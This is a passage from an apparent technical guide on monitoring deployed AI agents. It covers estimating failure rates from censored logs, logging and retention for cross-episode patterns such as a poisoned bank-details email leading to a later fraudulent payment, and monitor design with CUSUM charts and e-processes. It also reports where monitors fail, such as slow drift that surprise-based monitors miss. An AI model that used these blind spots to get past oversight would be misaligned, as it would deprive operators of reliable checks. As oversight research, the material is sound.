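The denominator is easy to get wrong when the data come from a ticket system, because an agent appears there only after a failure. With a constant hazard and an average gap of 45 days, 97 of the 200 agents would have a ticket in June. An analyst who counted only those 97 would divide about 2,900 agent-days by 133 failures and estimate one failure every 22 days, roughly twice the true rate.

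In *Analyzing Zero-Truncated Recurrent Events by Stratified Regression with Time-Varying Coefficients*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) faced this problem when studying emergency department visits for mental health by people under 18 in Alberta. Their records from 2010 to 2017 included only those who had at least one visit, so they used census data to estimate how many people of each age could have had one. In its simplest form, their calculation is the same sum of events divided by numbers at risk. The invoice firm can get its numbers at risk from a list of all deployed agents with their start and end dates, even if the list contains nothing about failures.

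Without such a list, one can still estimate the rate by assuming that all agents fail at the same constant rate. If μ is the average number of failures per agent, agents with at least one failure average μ/(1 − e^(−μ)) failures. Setting this equal to 133/97 gives μ = 0.67 in 30 days, or one failure every 45 days. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption of equal rates. If half the agents failed every 15 days on average and the other half every 90 days, this method would overestimate the average rate by 40%.

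### Gaps between failures

To find out whether one failure makes another more likely soon afterwards, the firm has to analyse the gaps between failures. Gill and Keiding suggest starting each agent's clock at its first failure inside the window and applying the Kaplan–Meier method to all the gaps from then on, including the unfinished (censored) ones. In the constant-hazard example, this leaves 36 complete gaps, 97 censored ones and 1,621 agent-days of observation. Dividing 1,621 by 36 gives an estimated mean gap of 45 days, so including the censored gaps removes the bias towards short ones.

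Using 36 failures instead of 133 makes the estimate less precise, raising its standard error from about 9% to about 17%. Logs from before the window can recover some of the lost information. For example, Agent B failed on 20 April and again on 8 June, so its gap was 42 days old when the window opened. That gap can enter the calculation at day 42 and end at day 49, just as an older agent enters late in the analysis of first failures.

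This approach depends on an agent's gaps being independent of each other. Barthel, Geerdens and colleagues (2018) explain why in *Dependence modeling for recurrent event times subject to right-censoring with D-vine copulas*. If the firm follows an agent for *C* days and the first gap lasts *G*₁ days, only *C* − *G*₁ days remain to observe the second. The censoring of later gaps therefore depends on the earlier ones, even if *C* is unrelated to the agent's behaviour.

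For example, suppose a firm watches 200 new agents for 30 days, and that 100 of them each fail every 10 days while the other 100 each fail every 25 days. The first group completes its second gap on day 20. The second group starts its second gap on day 25 and is watched for only five more days. Only agents from the first group are still under observation 10 days into their second gap, and all of them fail at that point. The Kaplan–Meier estimate would be that every second gap lasts 10 days, when half of them last 25.

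One solution is to give more weight to completed gaps that were more likely to be censored. *Nonparametric Marginal Analysis of Recurrent Events Data under Competing Risks* (Li, 2014) does this for repeated blood clots in dialysis patients. Let *G*(*y*) be the chance that the firm watches an agent for more than *y* days. Each completed gap gets a weight of 1/*G*(*y*), where *y* is the agent's total time under observation when the gap ends. If the firm watches a random half of the agents for 60 days and the rest for 30, the calculation for second gaps is as follows.

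| Agents | Second failure | Second gaps completed under observation | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 that fail every 10 days | Day 20 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 that fail every 25 days | Day 50 | 50 | 1/0.5 = 2 | 100 |

Weighting gives the correct result that half of the second gaps last 10 days and half last 25. It can't help if the firm watches every agent for 30 days, because then *G*(50) is zero and the records contain no completed 25-day second gap to weight.

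Barthel and colleagues instead model how each gap depends on earlier ones, and let the strength of this dependence change over time. They applied the model to asthma attacks in 232 children, but used only the first four gaps because few children had more than four attacks. A 30-day window on agents will often contain too few repeated failures to model even four gaps.

The firm can check for dependence by comparing two estimates of the average gap between failures. Suppose half its agents fail every 15 days on average and half every 90 days. Dividing total exposure by total failures gives 26 days. The same calculation restricted to the time after each agent's first failure gives 18 days, because the agents that fail often contribute most of that time. If gaps are independent and the hazard is constant, the two estimates should agree apart from chance. A clear difference suggests that agents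 differ, or that their risk changes after a failure.

### Extrapolating with a Weibull curve

A Weibull curve can be fitted to censored data and, unlike a Kaplan–Meier curve, continues past the end of the window. An agent that enters at age *e* and first fails at age *t* contributes f(*t*)/S(*e*) to the likelihood, where f is the probability density of the time to failure. An agent that is still working when observation ends at age *t* contributes S(*t*)/S(*e*). The fitted values of κ and *s* maximize the product of these contributions.

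If 10 of the firm's 200 new agents fail by day 30, κ is approximately 10 divided by the sum of ln(30/*t*ᵢ) over the 10 failure ages. Suppose this gives 1.5, which suggests a rising hazard. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.7 to 2.6. The next table shows the share of agents that would have failed by each age if κ were at the bottom, middle or top of that range.

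| κ | Day 15 | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 3% | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 5% | 14% | 23% |
| 2.56 | 1% | 5% | 26% | 57% |

At day 15, the curves differ by only about four failures among the 200 agents, but by day 90 they range from 11% to 57%. This range also holds only if no new fault, such as one that starts on day 45, changes the curve's shape after day 30.

The firm could learn much more by continuing to observe 40 of the agents until day 90. It would then expect to see about four, nine or 23 failures among them, depending on which curve is right. If it can't wait, it should report the estimate for the first 30 days separately from any forecast, and give the forecast as a range.

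### When the reason for stopping matters

The methods so far assume that the end of observation is unrelated to an agent's risk of failure. A fixed closing date such as 30 June usually satisfies this assumption. Censoring is *informative* if agents that leave the record have a different risk from otherwise similar agents that stay in it.

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The researchers ran nine models on 178 requests that scientists had sent to an AI agent, and had three language models judge the results. Of the 1,602 runs, 1,354 stopped cleanly, and a majority of the judges rated 47.4% of these fully successful. None of the other 248 runs got that rating from a majority. In 224 of them, the model had reached the limit on how much text it could take in.

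Dropping the 248 cut-off runs as incomplete would give a success rate of 47.4%, whereas counting them as failures gives 40.1%. The difference is much larger for some models. Nemotron 3 Ultra was cut off in 64.6% of its runs and Muse Spark 1.2 in 52.8%, while the four best models were cut off in at most 3.9%. Since none of the cut-off runs succeeded, dropping them would multiply Nemotron's success rate by 2.8, Muse Spark's by 2.1, and those of the best four by at most 1.04.

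Runs seem to have reached the limit partly because of poor performance. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the same text limit as Muse Spark and was never cut off. Muse Spark used up its space faster, and the judges tagged 30.5% of their assessments of it with "tool thrashing", compared with 5.1% across all models.

How to count these runs depends on which limit the firm is asking about. If the agent will have the same limit in service, a run that reaches it without finishing is a failure. With a higher limit, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 40.1%, if none of the 248 runs would have succeeded, to 55.6%, if all of them would have.

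Brueckner and colleagues also excluded some requests from K-Bench, keeping only the 178 of the 200 they drew that ran under all nine models, since some models refuse certain requests. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the results may not apply to the kinds of request that a model might refuse.

Operators create a similar problem when they shut down agents that begin to misbehave. Suppose the firm stops 40 of its 200 agents on day 10 because they have started to make odd entries, and eight of the remaining 160 fail by day 30. The Kaplan–Meier method treats the 40 as ordinary censored agents and estimates that 5% of agents fail within 30 days. That estimate is probably too low, because the firm stopped those 40 when they looked likely to fail.

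A firm that will keep stopping suspicious agents can avoid this problem by estimating the *cumulative incidence*, the share of agents that fail under that policy. Here it is 8/200, or 4%, and another 20% are stopped before failing. These numbers don't show how the agents would behave without the policy, and no statistical method can determine that from the record alone. Li cites a 1975 result by Tsiatis that, when one kind of ending prevents another, the data can't identify the separate risks without an assumption about how they are related.

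The firm can still calculate how much the assumption matters. In the next table, the hazard of the 40 stopped agents is a multiple of the hazard of the 160 that continued.

| Assumption about the 40 stopped agents | How many would have failed by day 30 | Share of all 200 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None would have failed | 0 | 4% |
| Same hazard as the others (Kaplan–Meier) | 2 | 5% |
| Four times the hazard | 7 | 8% |
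| Seven times the hazard | 12 | 10% |
| All would have failed | 40 | 24% |

The first and last rows are bounds that hold for these 200 agents no matter why some were stopped. The distance between the bounds equals the share of agents stopped, so they are useful only if that share is small. The rows in between help to find where a decision would change. If the firm would accept a failure rate of up to 10%, its decision is sound unless the stopped agents had more than about seven times the hazard of the others. That seems quite possible for agents that had already started to misbehave.

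To judge which row is most realistic, the firm should record why each agent stopped and what it was doing beforehand. It can then compare the stopped agents with those that continued, for example by how many of their entries were corrected in the previous week. A large difference would suggest informative censoring. Finding no difference would be only mildly reassuring, since the operator may have reacted to something the log doesn't contain.

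The best check is to let some of the suspicious agents continue where they can do no harm. The firm could choose 10 of the 40 at random and run them in a copy of its system that can't send payments. If five of the 10 fail by day 30, the firm should estimate that 20 of the 40 would have failed if they hadn't been stopped, for an overall failure rate of (8 + 20)/200, or 14%. With only 10 agents, the 95% confidence interval for their failure rate is wide and corresponds to an overall rate of about 8% to 20%, but most of that range is well above the 5% that the Kaplan–Meier method gave.

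## Collecting records in which a pattern across episodes can be seen

The estimates in the previous section need a complete history for each agent, with its start date and all its failures. Many logs don't provide this because engineers designed them for fixing one error at a time. Suppose the invoice firm records everything from April to July, including the April email and the July payment in the bank-details fraud described earlier. If the two records carry different agent names, or the firm has deleted the first by July, nobody can connect them, and the long window doesn't help the firm detect the fraud. To prevent this, the firm has to make most of its record-keeping decisions before the window opens, since it can rarely add a missing identifier afterwards.

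### Identifiers that survive a restart

Software often gives an agent a new name each time it restarts. If agent B from the first section restarted under a new name after each of its three failures, the log would show three agents with one failure each.

The firm needs permanent identifiers for four things.

| Identifier | What it links |
|---|---|
| Agent | Failures before and after a restart |
| Memory store | Agents that share a memory, or a new agent and the old one whose memory it inherited |
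| User (here, the supplier) | Events that affect one supplier but involve several agents |
| Version of the model, instructions and memory software | Failures that began after the same change |

The version also affects how to interpret a monitor's alarms. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, calibrated a monitor on agents using one small language model, then applied it to agents using another, with the same tasks and tools. The monitor ranked a failed run above a healthy one 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. After recalibration on the second model, this rose to about 89%.

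Each episode also needs its own number, which the agent should pass to every program it calls. Otherwise the accounting system's log and the agent's log may be impossible to match. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists fragmented logs among the obstacles to monitoring and notes that agent identifiers are neither standardised nor mature. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It is good evidence of what practitioners think is missing, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is.

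The firm's identifiers are of limited use outside the firm. If a supplier also uses an agent, part of a pattern may be in the supplier's log. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Companies that share a platform could agree on common identifiers in advance. When the firm's agent deals with an unknown agent on the open internet, the firm can only record its own side of the exchange, including any message and invoice numbers that might later help match it to the other side's records.

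### When two events count as the same failure

When a failure seems to recur, engineers may not yet know whether the failures share a cause. The firm therefore needs a written rule for linking events provisionally. For example, two wrong payments could count as "suspected same" if they involve the same kind of error and share an agent, a memory store, a supplier or a version. They would become "confirmed same" once an engineer had traced both to one cause.

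The rule also has to specify when a failure ends. Suppose an agent fails on days 45, 46 and 47, until someone corrects its memory, and fails again on days 90 and 91. Counting every bad day gives five failures with an average gap of 11.5 days. Counting failures of the same kind within a week of each other as one gives two failures, starting 45 days apart, which makes the cycle obvious. The firm may want to report both counts, since the first is more useful for estimating the damage and the second for finding the cause.

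A successful retry is a poor reason to close a ticket as a one-off failure. Dubey reran 55 failed runs from an earlier step without changing anything, and on average 16% succeeded.

The firm should write the rule before it looks at the data, because someone who decides case by case can create or hide a pattern by merging or splitting events. To test the rule, two reviewers can apply it separately to the same 50 pairs of events. Suppose both call six pairs the same failure and 38 pairs different, and they disagree about the other six. They agree on 88% of the pairs, but that figure is high mainly because most pairs are obviously unrelated. Of the 12 pairs that at least one reviewer called the same failure, they agree on only half, so the rule needs revising.

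There is no standard rule for collecting these records. Rao and colleagues cite research finding that each public database of AI incidents uses its own criteria, and practitioners at the workshops complained more generally that they lacked trusted guidelines for monitoring.

### What to log

For each episode, the log should contain the trigger, the inputs, every call to other software with its full result, the reason the episode stopped, and any correction a person made later. It should also record when each episode was due, because an episode that never ran leaves no entries.

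To find patterns across episodes, the firm also needs to log everything that lasts beyond an episode. Each entry in an agent's memory, and each change to the supplier file, should carry the number of the episode in which it was made, and the record of each episode should list the entries the agent read. A reviewer who starts with the July payment can then look up which episode the account number came from and find the April email. A program can use the same links to search all 6,000 episodes for a known pattern, such as a payment to an account that an email changed within the past 120 days.

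Dubey's results suggest that tool call results are more useful than data from inside the model. In four sets of runs, the monitor ranked runs just as well without its measure of the probability the model assigned to its own words. Checks based on tool results did better than the monitor. One program recomputed each total from the figures the agent had received and checked whether the agent had made every required call. It caught 96% of failures with no false alarms on 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of the healthy runs.

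Dubey had written the checks after seeing failures of this type, so 120 runs collected later provide a fairer test. On those runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of the failures, again without a false alarm. A program can recompute the totals in these tasks, as it can for invoices but not for all office work. A firm that logs only its agents' final replies can't run such checks.

### How long to keep it

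If the firm keeps each record for *R* days, and a pattern takes *L* days from first event to last, the firm has both the first and last records for *R* − *L* days, and someone has to notice the problem in that time. With a 90-day limit, the firm would delete the April email one day before a payment that comes 91 days after it. With a 183-day limit, it would have 92 days to discover the connection. To see a year-end fault twice, it would have to keep records for more than a year.

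The EU's AI Act will set a minimum period for keeping logs from uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. The legal text in the European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Under Article 26(6), deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*.

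These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to delay them, partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

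An agent that only processes invoices is probably not high-risk, so a firm using one would have to choose its own log retention period. *AI logging under the EU AI Act*, a consultants' article on datenschutz-notizen, treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. That is a reasonable starting point for this firm, but it is too short for any failure that recurs every six months or less often.

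Privacy law limits how long records can be kept. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a firm keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and people can demand erasure in some circumstances. Removing names may not make the records anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an agent's activities could help an outsider identify its user, even if the agent's identifier reveals nothing.

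As a compromise, a firm could keep the full text for six months and a much smaller record for two years. The small record would contain the identifiers, dates, types of action, memory entries read and written, and any failures. It could replace each account number with a code that stays the same for that account. This would be enough to link a payment to a change of bank details a year earlier. The coded record will usually still count as personal data, so the firm needs a documented reason for keeping it. If someone discovers a new kind of failure after seven months, the firm will already have deleted the text that might explain the early cases.

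Whenever the firm deletes a record early, it should leave a dated note of the deletion. Otherwise an analyst could mistake the gap for a period without failures.

### Which episodes to review

Storing episodes is usually cheap compared with paying people to read them. If each episode takes up one megabyte, 6,000 episodes fit on a memory stick, but reading them at 15 minutes each would take a person 1,500 hours. Rao and colleagues report that practitioners see cost as a barrier to monitoring, and list the overhead of long-term tracking as a separate barrier. The firm should therefore log every episode but may have to limit its review to a sample.

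Suppose a firm can review 600 of its agents' 6,000 episodes, or 10%, and wants to find patterns that span several episodes of the same agent. If it chooses episodes at random, each one has a 10% chance of selection, so the firm sees both episodes of only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of two-episode patterns. For three-episode patterns, the share falls to 0.1%. If it instead chooses 20 agents at random and reviews all 600 of their episodes, it sees on average 10% of the patterns, however many episodes each one spans. With either method, it sees on average the same number of failures that are visible in a single episode.

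The chance of seeing at least one case also depends on how the failures are spread. The next table assumes that June contains 20 two-episode patterns that share no episodes, and that reviewers recognise a failure if they have read all its parts. The last column concerns a different fault that makes a single agent fail every day.

| Episodes reviewed | At least one pattern seen, if 20 agents have one each | At least one pattern seen, if two agents have ten each | The agent that fails every day seen at least once |
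|---|---|---|---|
| 600 at random | 18% | 18% | 96% |
| All episodes of 20 agents | 89% | 19% | 10% |
| All episodes of 10 agents, and 300 at random from the rest | 68% | 15% | 81% |

A followed cohort is good at revealing patterns that could develop in any agent, but usually misses a fault confined to one or two agents. A thin random sample is likely to include an agent that fails every day, but rarely contains both halves of a pattern. A firm that doesn't know which kind of failure it faces should use the mix. It can improve the mix with no drawback by taking at least one episode from each of the other 190 agents, which would raise the chance of including an agent that fails every day from 81% to 100%. None of the three designs does well if two agents have all the patterns, so the firm should search the complete log by computer for patterns it already knows.

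The firm should choose the cohort at random before the window opens and keep the records of any member it later retires. If several agents share a memory, the firm should follow all of them, because one agent might store the false bank details and another make the payment. Reviewers will also change what they are watching. If they correct the bank details in April, there will be no fraudulent payment in July. They should still correct the details, but the firm should record the pattern as interrupted rather than absent.

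The thin sample becomes more useful if reviewers can follow up a suspicion. A reviewer who finds a July payment odd can retrieve the linked April episode even though it wasn't sampled. At best, this raises the share of patterns found through their second episode from 1% to 10%. Following up doesn't help if the payment looks normal, as it would here.

### Who or what reviews them

People can notice connections that nobody wrote a rule for, but only if they see the episodes involved. The firm should assign each reviewer to particular agents rather than particular days, so that the person who reads an agent's July records has also read its April ones. If reviewers work month by month, the periods they review should overlap.

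A second language model can read far more than a person. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on 161 prompts taken from labelled runs. It caught 55% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases where an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those where a tool returned corrupted material. Dubey's statistical monitor caught all the corrupted cases in the same set of runs. Newer models would probably make better judges, but the comparison suggests that a firm gains more by adding a different kind of reviewer than another of the same kind.

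### How much history a monitor must read

An automatic monitor usually reads a limited stretch of an agent's recent work. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested how long that stretch should be. Their monitor is a small language model that reads a software task and an agent's latest steps, then predicts whether the agent will fail. They evaluated it on 100 tasks with five runs each, using five limits on false alarms that ranged from 5% to 25% of successful runs. The table shows the share of failing runs caught, averaged over those limits.

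| Recent steps read | Agent using Qwen3.5-9B | Agent using Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 47% |
| 4 | 53% | 51% |
| 8 | 58% | 53% |
| 16 | 59% | 53% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that two steps are too few and that eight and 16 are about equally good. The differences are small, and some are probably noise, since four steps did worse than two with the smaller model. But at the strictest limit on false alarms, the monitor caught more failures when it read 16 steps than when it read eight, by about five percentage points with one model and seven with the other. The monitor could take in only 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). If the same cap applied to the 16-step version, that version may have had to leave out details, which would hide part of the benefit of a longer history.

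They also tried adding a short summary of the whole run, with counts of loops and backtracking, but in most cases this made the monitor slightly worse. They always kept the most recent step that had changed the code, however old it was. The invoice firm could similarly always show its monitor the last change to a supplier's bank details. The experiment doesn't show how many earlier episodes the firm should include, because it covered only single runs of up to 100 steps.

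Dubey compared a monitor that uses earlier steps with one that evaluates each step without them. The first monitor predicts each step from those before it and adds up small deviations from its predictions until the total crosses a threshold. In 1,002 runs with deliberately inserted failures, the first monitor's advantage grew with the number of steps left after the failure began.

| Steps after the failure began | Extra share of failures caught by using history |
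|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 9 percentage points |
| 4 to 8 | 14 percentage points |
| 9 or more | 40 percentage points |

A monitor's memory is most valuable for failures that develop slowly. In a collection of 771 failed runs from another research group, 61% ended within three steps of the failure beginning, and 7% continued for nine or more. In most of these runs, a monitor would have had little time to use its memory.

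The results were much weaker for failures that arose naturally. Dubey ran agents 30 times at a setting that makes their output more random, and 11 runs failed. The behavioural monitors caught one of three invented figures and ranked the failed runs no better than chance. Even after they were adjusted for that setting, they wrongly flagged 36% of healthy runs. Seven of the failed runs stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checked for a final answer caught all seven. Eleven failures are too few for a reliable estimate, but a firm should be wary of choosing a monitor only because it detects inserted failures.

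Slow drift is particularly hard to detect. All of Dubey's monitors that look for surprising steps missed it, presumably because each step closely resembles the one before. A measure of the whole run's consistency detected it, but only weakly. This suggests that a firm should compare an agent with a fixed point in its past. If an invoice agent checks bank details slightly less carefully every day, day 60 will look much like day 59 but may look quite different from the first week.

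### Summaries for reading across sessions

To connect the April email with the July payment, a reviewer or monitor needs access to 92 daily episodes. If each contains 15,000 words, the total is about 1.4 million, too many for a person or many language models to read. *Hierarchical summaries* reduce the amount of reading. A model summarises each episode in perhaps 200 words, or about 18,000 words in total, then combines the daily summaries into weekly ones and the weekly summaries into monthly ones. A reviewer starts with the monthly summary and follows links to the full records wherever something looks odd.

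The model may drop the first half of a pattern because it looked unimportant at the time, as a routine change of bank details would. Suppose each round of summarising has a 90% chance of keeping any given detail. Both halves of a two-episode pattern then have a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of surviving two rounds, and a 53% chance of surviving three. An agent whose memory software rewrites its notes loses facts in the same way, so the summaries could hide the kind of failure that the firm hopes to find.

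The firm can avoid much of this loss by having ordinary software copy certain facts unchanged into every level of summary. For the invoice agents, these would include each change to bank details, price lists, payment rules and software versions, with the number of the episode in which it happened. The model would summarise only the rest. To test this, the firm could plant a few patterns in copies of its records, each made of two parts several weeks apart, and count how many a reviewer finds by starting from the monthly summaries.

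## Monitoring continuously and through updates to the agent

A firm that uses a fixed window analyses the record only after the window closes. If its records are good enough, it can instead monitor its agents continuously and act as soon as failures become more frequent. But frequent checks produce false alarms, and the firm will often update its agents before it has watched any version for long.

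### False alarms from repeated checks

Suppose the 200 invoice agents fail once per 1,000 agent-days, so the firm sees an average of 0.2 failures a day, or six a month. It decides to investigate on any day with two or more failures. If failures are independent, the chance of this on a given day is 1.8%, below the usual 5% standard. But the chance of at least one false alarm is 41% in 30 days and 99.8% in a year, even though the agents haven't changed.

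Testing the whole record each time, instead of only the latest day, reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them. If the firm repeats a test with a 5% error rate after each new batch of data, the chance of at least one false alarm reaches about 25% by the 20th check and 32% by the 50th. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that any test designed for a fixed sample will eventually raise a false alarm if someone keeps applying it to an endless stream of data.

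The firm could divide the 5% by the number of checks it plans, but it would then have to decide in advance when to stop monitoring, and the stricter threshold would make it miss more real changes. Methods designed for continuous monitoring do better. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) gives two main measures of their performance: the *average run length*, which is the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay between a real change and the alarm.

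### CUSUM charts

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s, is good at detecting a small, lasting rise. To detect a doubling of the failure rate, the invoice firm would use it as follows:

1. Set the normal rate, λ₀ = 0.2 failures a day, and the rate it wants to detect, λ₁ = 0.4.
2. Start a score at zero and add 1 for each failure.
3. Between failures, lower the score steadily by (λ₁ − λ₀)/ln(λ₁/λ₀) = 0.29 a day, but never below zero.
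4. Raise an alarm when the score reaches a chosen threshold.

Since 0.29 lies between the two rates, the score tends to fall when failures occur at the normal rate and climb when they occur at double that rate. Because the score cannot drop below zero, a long good period cannot cancel out recent failures.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
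| 4 | 263 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 580 days | 35 days |
| 6 | 1,225 days | 44 days |

Each point added to the threshold roughly doubles the time between false alarms and adds about nine days to the delay. With a threshold of 5, the firm would have about 14 failures before the alarm, instead of the seven it would normally have in 35 days. These delays assume the score is zero when the failure rate doubles. The score is often a little higher, so the alarm comes sooner.

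A simpler rule is to raise an alarm after any 30-day month with at least 11 failures. This gives a false alarm about every 700 days and takes about 46 days to detect the doubling, compared with 38 days for a CUSUM with equally rare false alarms. A larger fleet helps much more. With 2,000 agents and a CUSUM threshold of 8.2, false alarms are still about 580 days apart, but the delay falls to six days.

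The firm has to know the normal rate, but six failures in June are too few to estimate it well. If the true rate were 0.3 a day, about one month in five would have six or fewer failures, and the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would raise a false alarm about every 85 days. The firm should estimate the normal rate from a longer period if it can, and test the threshold on simulated data with several plausible rates. *CGR-CUSUM* (2022), which develops such charts for monitoring failures among patients, also recommends simulation for estimating the time between false alarms.

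An outage that makes 50 agents fail at once would set off the alarm immediately, which is probably useful, but the firm should count the outage as one failure when it estimates the normal rate. CUSUMs can also work within a single run. Dubey, for example, used one to add up small deviations from an agent's expected behaviour.

### E-processes

A CUSUM that averages 580 days between false alarms still has about a 47% chance of raising one in its first year. That may be too high if an alarm takes every agent out of service. An *e-process* limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the firm checks or how long it keeps monitoring.

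An e-process works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is still normal. The firm starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each day it multiplies the stake by 2ˣe^(−0.2), where *x* is the number of failures that day. This factor is the likelihood ratio of the doubled rate to the normal rate. It equals 0.82 on a day without failures, 1.64 with one failure and 3.27 with two.

At the normal rate, the average factor is 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality (1939) implies that a fair bet has at most an α chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1/α. If the firm raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%.

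If the rate has already doubled when the firm starts, the alarm takes about 42 days on average. But after 100 normal days, the stake has typically shrunk to about 0.002, and a doubling would then take about 121 days to detect. The firm could instead split the stake into 12 equal parts and start betting one part each month. The newest part would have lost little when the rate doubled, so the alarm would take about 81 days.

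Farran uses a similar mixture in a monitor for probability forecasts, with a new part for every observation. Parts that start later get smaller stakes, so they need stronger evidence to raise an alarm. The monitor also compares new values with all the earlier ones, so the evidence of a change fades as the new values become normal, and a change that isn't detected fairly soon may never be detected.

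*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stronger guarantee, which limits the probability of a false alarm instead of the average frequency of false alarms, often leads to longer delays. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) developed an intermediate option in *E-detectors*. The firm starts a new e-process every day, each with a full stake, and adds up their values. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 580, the average time to a false alarm is at least 580 days. This works even when the firm doesn't know the exact distribution of its data, provided it can construct a valid e-process.

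*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea within a single agent run. A separate model scores each step, and the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far are in a failing run than in a successful one. Because this ratio is an estimate, Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee the rate of false alarms, so the method sets the alarm threshold from a calibration set of successful runs. A firm needs at least 59 of these runs to be 95% confident of wrongly stopping at most 5% of successful runs. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, so an update to the agent can invalidate it.

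### The length of a rolling window

Many dashboards just show the number of failures in a rolling window, such as the last seven or 30 days. The next table compares three window lengths for the 200 invoice agents. For each length, the alarm threshold is a count that has about a 1% chance of being reached at the normal rate. The last four columns give the chance of an alarm on a single check, either some time after the rate doubles or at the end of a three-day burst at ten times the normal rate.

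| Window | Alarm at | 7 days after doubling | 30 days after | 90 days after | End of three-day burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 failures | 15% | 15% | 15% | 81% |
| 30 days | 13 failures | 4% | 42% | 42% | 36% |
| 90 days | 29 failures | 2% | 18% | 90% | 15% |

The seven-day window is best for detecting the burst, but it contains too few failures to reveal a doubled rate reliably. The 90-day window will probably reveal the doubling eventually, but at first the earlier, normal days dilute the increase.

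A firm can run all three windows, but it has to raise the thresholds to avoid nearly three times as many false alarms. Thresholds of 6, 14 and 31 keep the combined chance of a false alarm at about 1% per check. The seven-day window then has a 67% chance of catching the burst, down from 81%, and the 90-day window has an 82% chance of catching the doubling after 90 days, down from 90%. These reductions are fairly small, given that the firm can watch for both kinds of change. If the firm checks every day, it needs even higher thresholds, which it can find by simulating a year without any change.

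CUSUMs are usually a better choice than rolling windows. *Poisson-FOCuS* (2022), a paper on detecting gamma-ray bursts, explains that a window test requires choosing the length of the burst in advance, while a CUSUM requires choosing its size. It proves that for every window test there is a CUSUM that raises an alarm whenever the window test does. But a CUSUM designed for one size of change isn't ideal for others, so the firm would need several to cover both a doubling and a tenfold rise.

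None of these methods is much use for very rare failures. If a failure occurs once per 100,000 agent-days, the 200 agents would have one about every 500 days, and it would take years to notice that the rate had doubled. The firm should investigate every such failure individually.

### A changed agent or a changed judge

The number of recorded failures can also rise because the monitor has changed. Many firms use a language model to judge their agents' work, and the supplier may update that model without telling them. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) tests a way to tell whether the system has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

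The method needs a set of *anchors*, past items that people have rated. The judge regularly scores a randomly chosen anchor along with the new items. Neither the anchors nor their human ratings change, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings shifts, the judge must have changed. One e-process monitors this gap and another monitors the scores of new items. If the anchor process raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the new-item process does, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If only the new-item process raises an alarm, the verdict is that the system has changed.

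Li tested this on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from one dataset of rated assistant replies and another of rated summaries. The table compares three ways to monitor the same anchor scores. The rolling z-test, which Li describes as the industry default, repeats a test at the 5% level after every new score. Page–Hinkley is a relative of the CUSUM, and Li set its threshold using 60 other streams that contained no change.

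| Method | False alarms on streams without drift (replies, summaries) | Detection of a subtle change of judge model (replies, summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% |
| E-process | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% |

The z-test's detections are weak evidence of drift because it also raises so many alarms when there is none. In 16 of 60 streams of replies, it raised its alarm before the change. Page–Hinkley, an older method, also controlled false alarms, but this version missed most of the subtle changes. It is only one detector with one set of settings, so the comparison isn't strong evidence against CUSUMs in general.

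Li then made the judge stricter by changing its instructions, and in half the streams also made the system worse. With 200 anchors, one scored after every fifth item, and an allowance of 300 items, the method correctly reported a changed judge in 110 of 120 streams of replies and all 120 streams of summaries. Using too few anchors could lead a firm to withdraw a healthy agent. In another test, with 50 anchors and one scored every 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams of replies where only the judge had changed.

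When both the agent and the judge have changed, the method reports only the change in the judge, so the firm has to test the agent again once it has a reliable judge. The method can also miss a change that affects the judge on only one topic, and the human ratings may become outdated as standards change. The invoice firm's anchors should include known failures, to check that the judge still catches them.

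### Changes that no release explains

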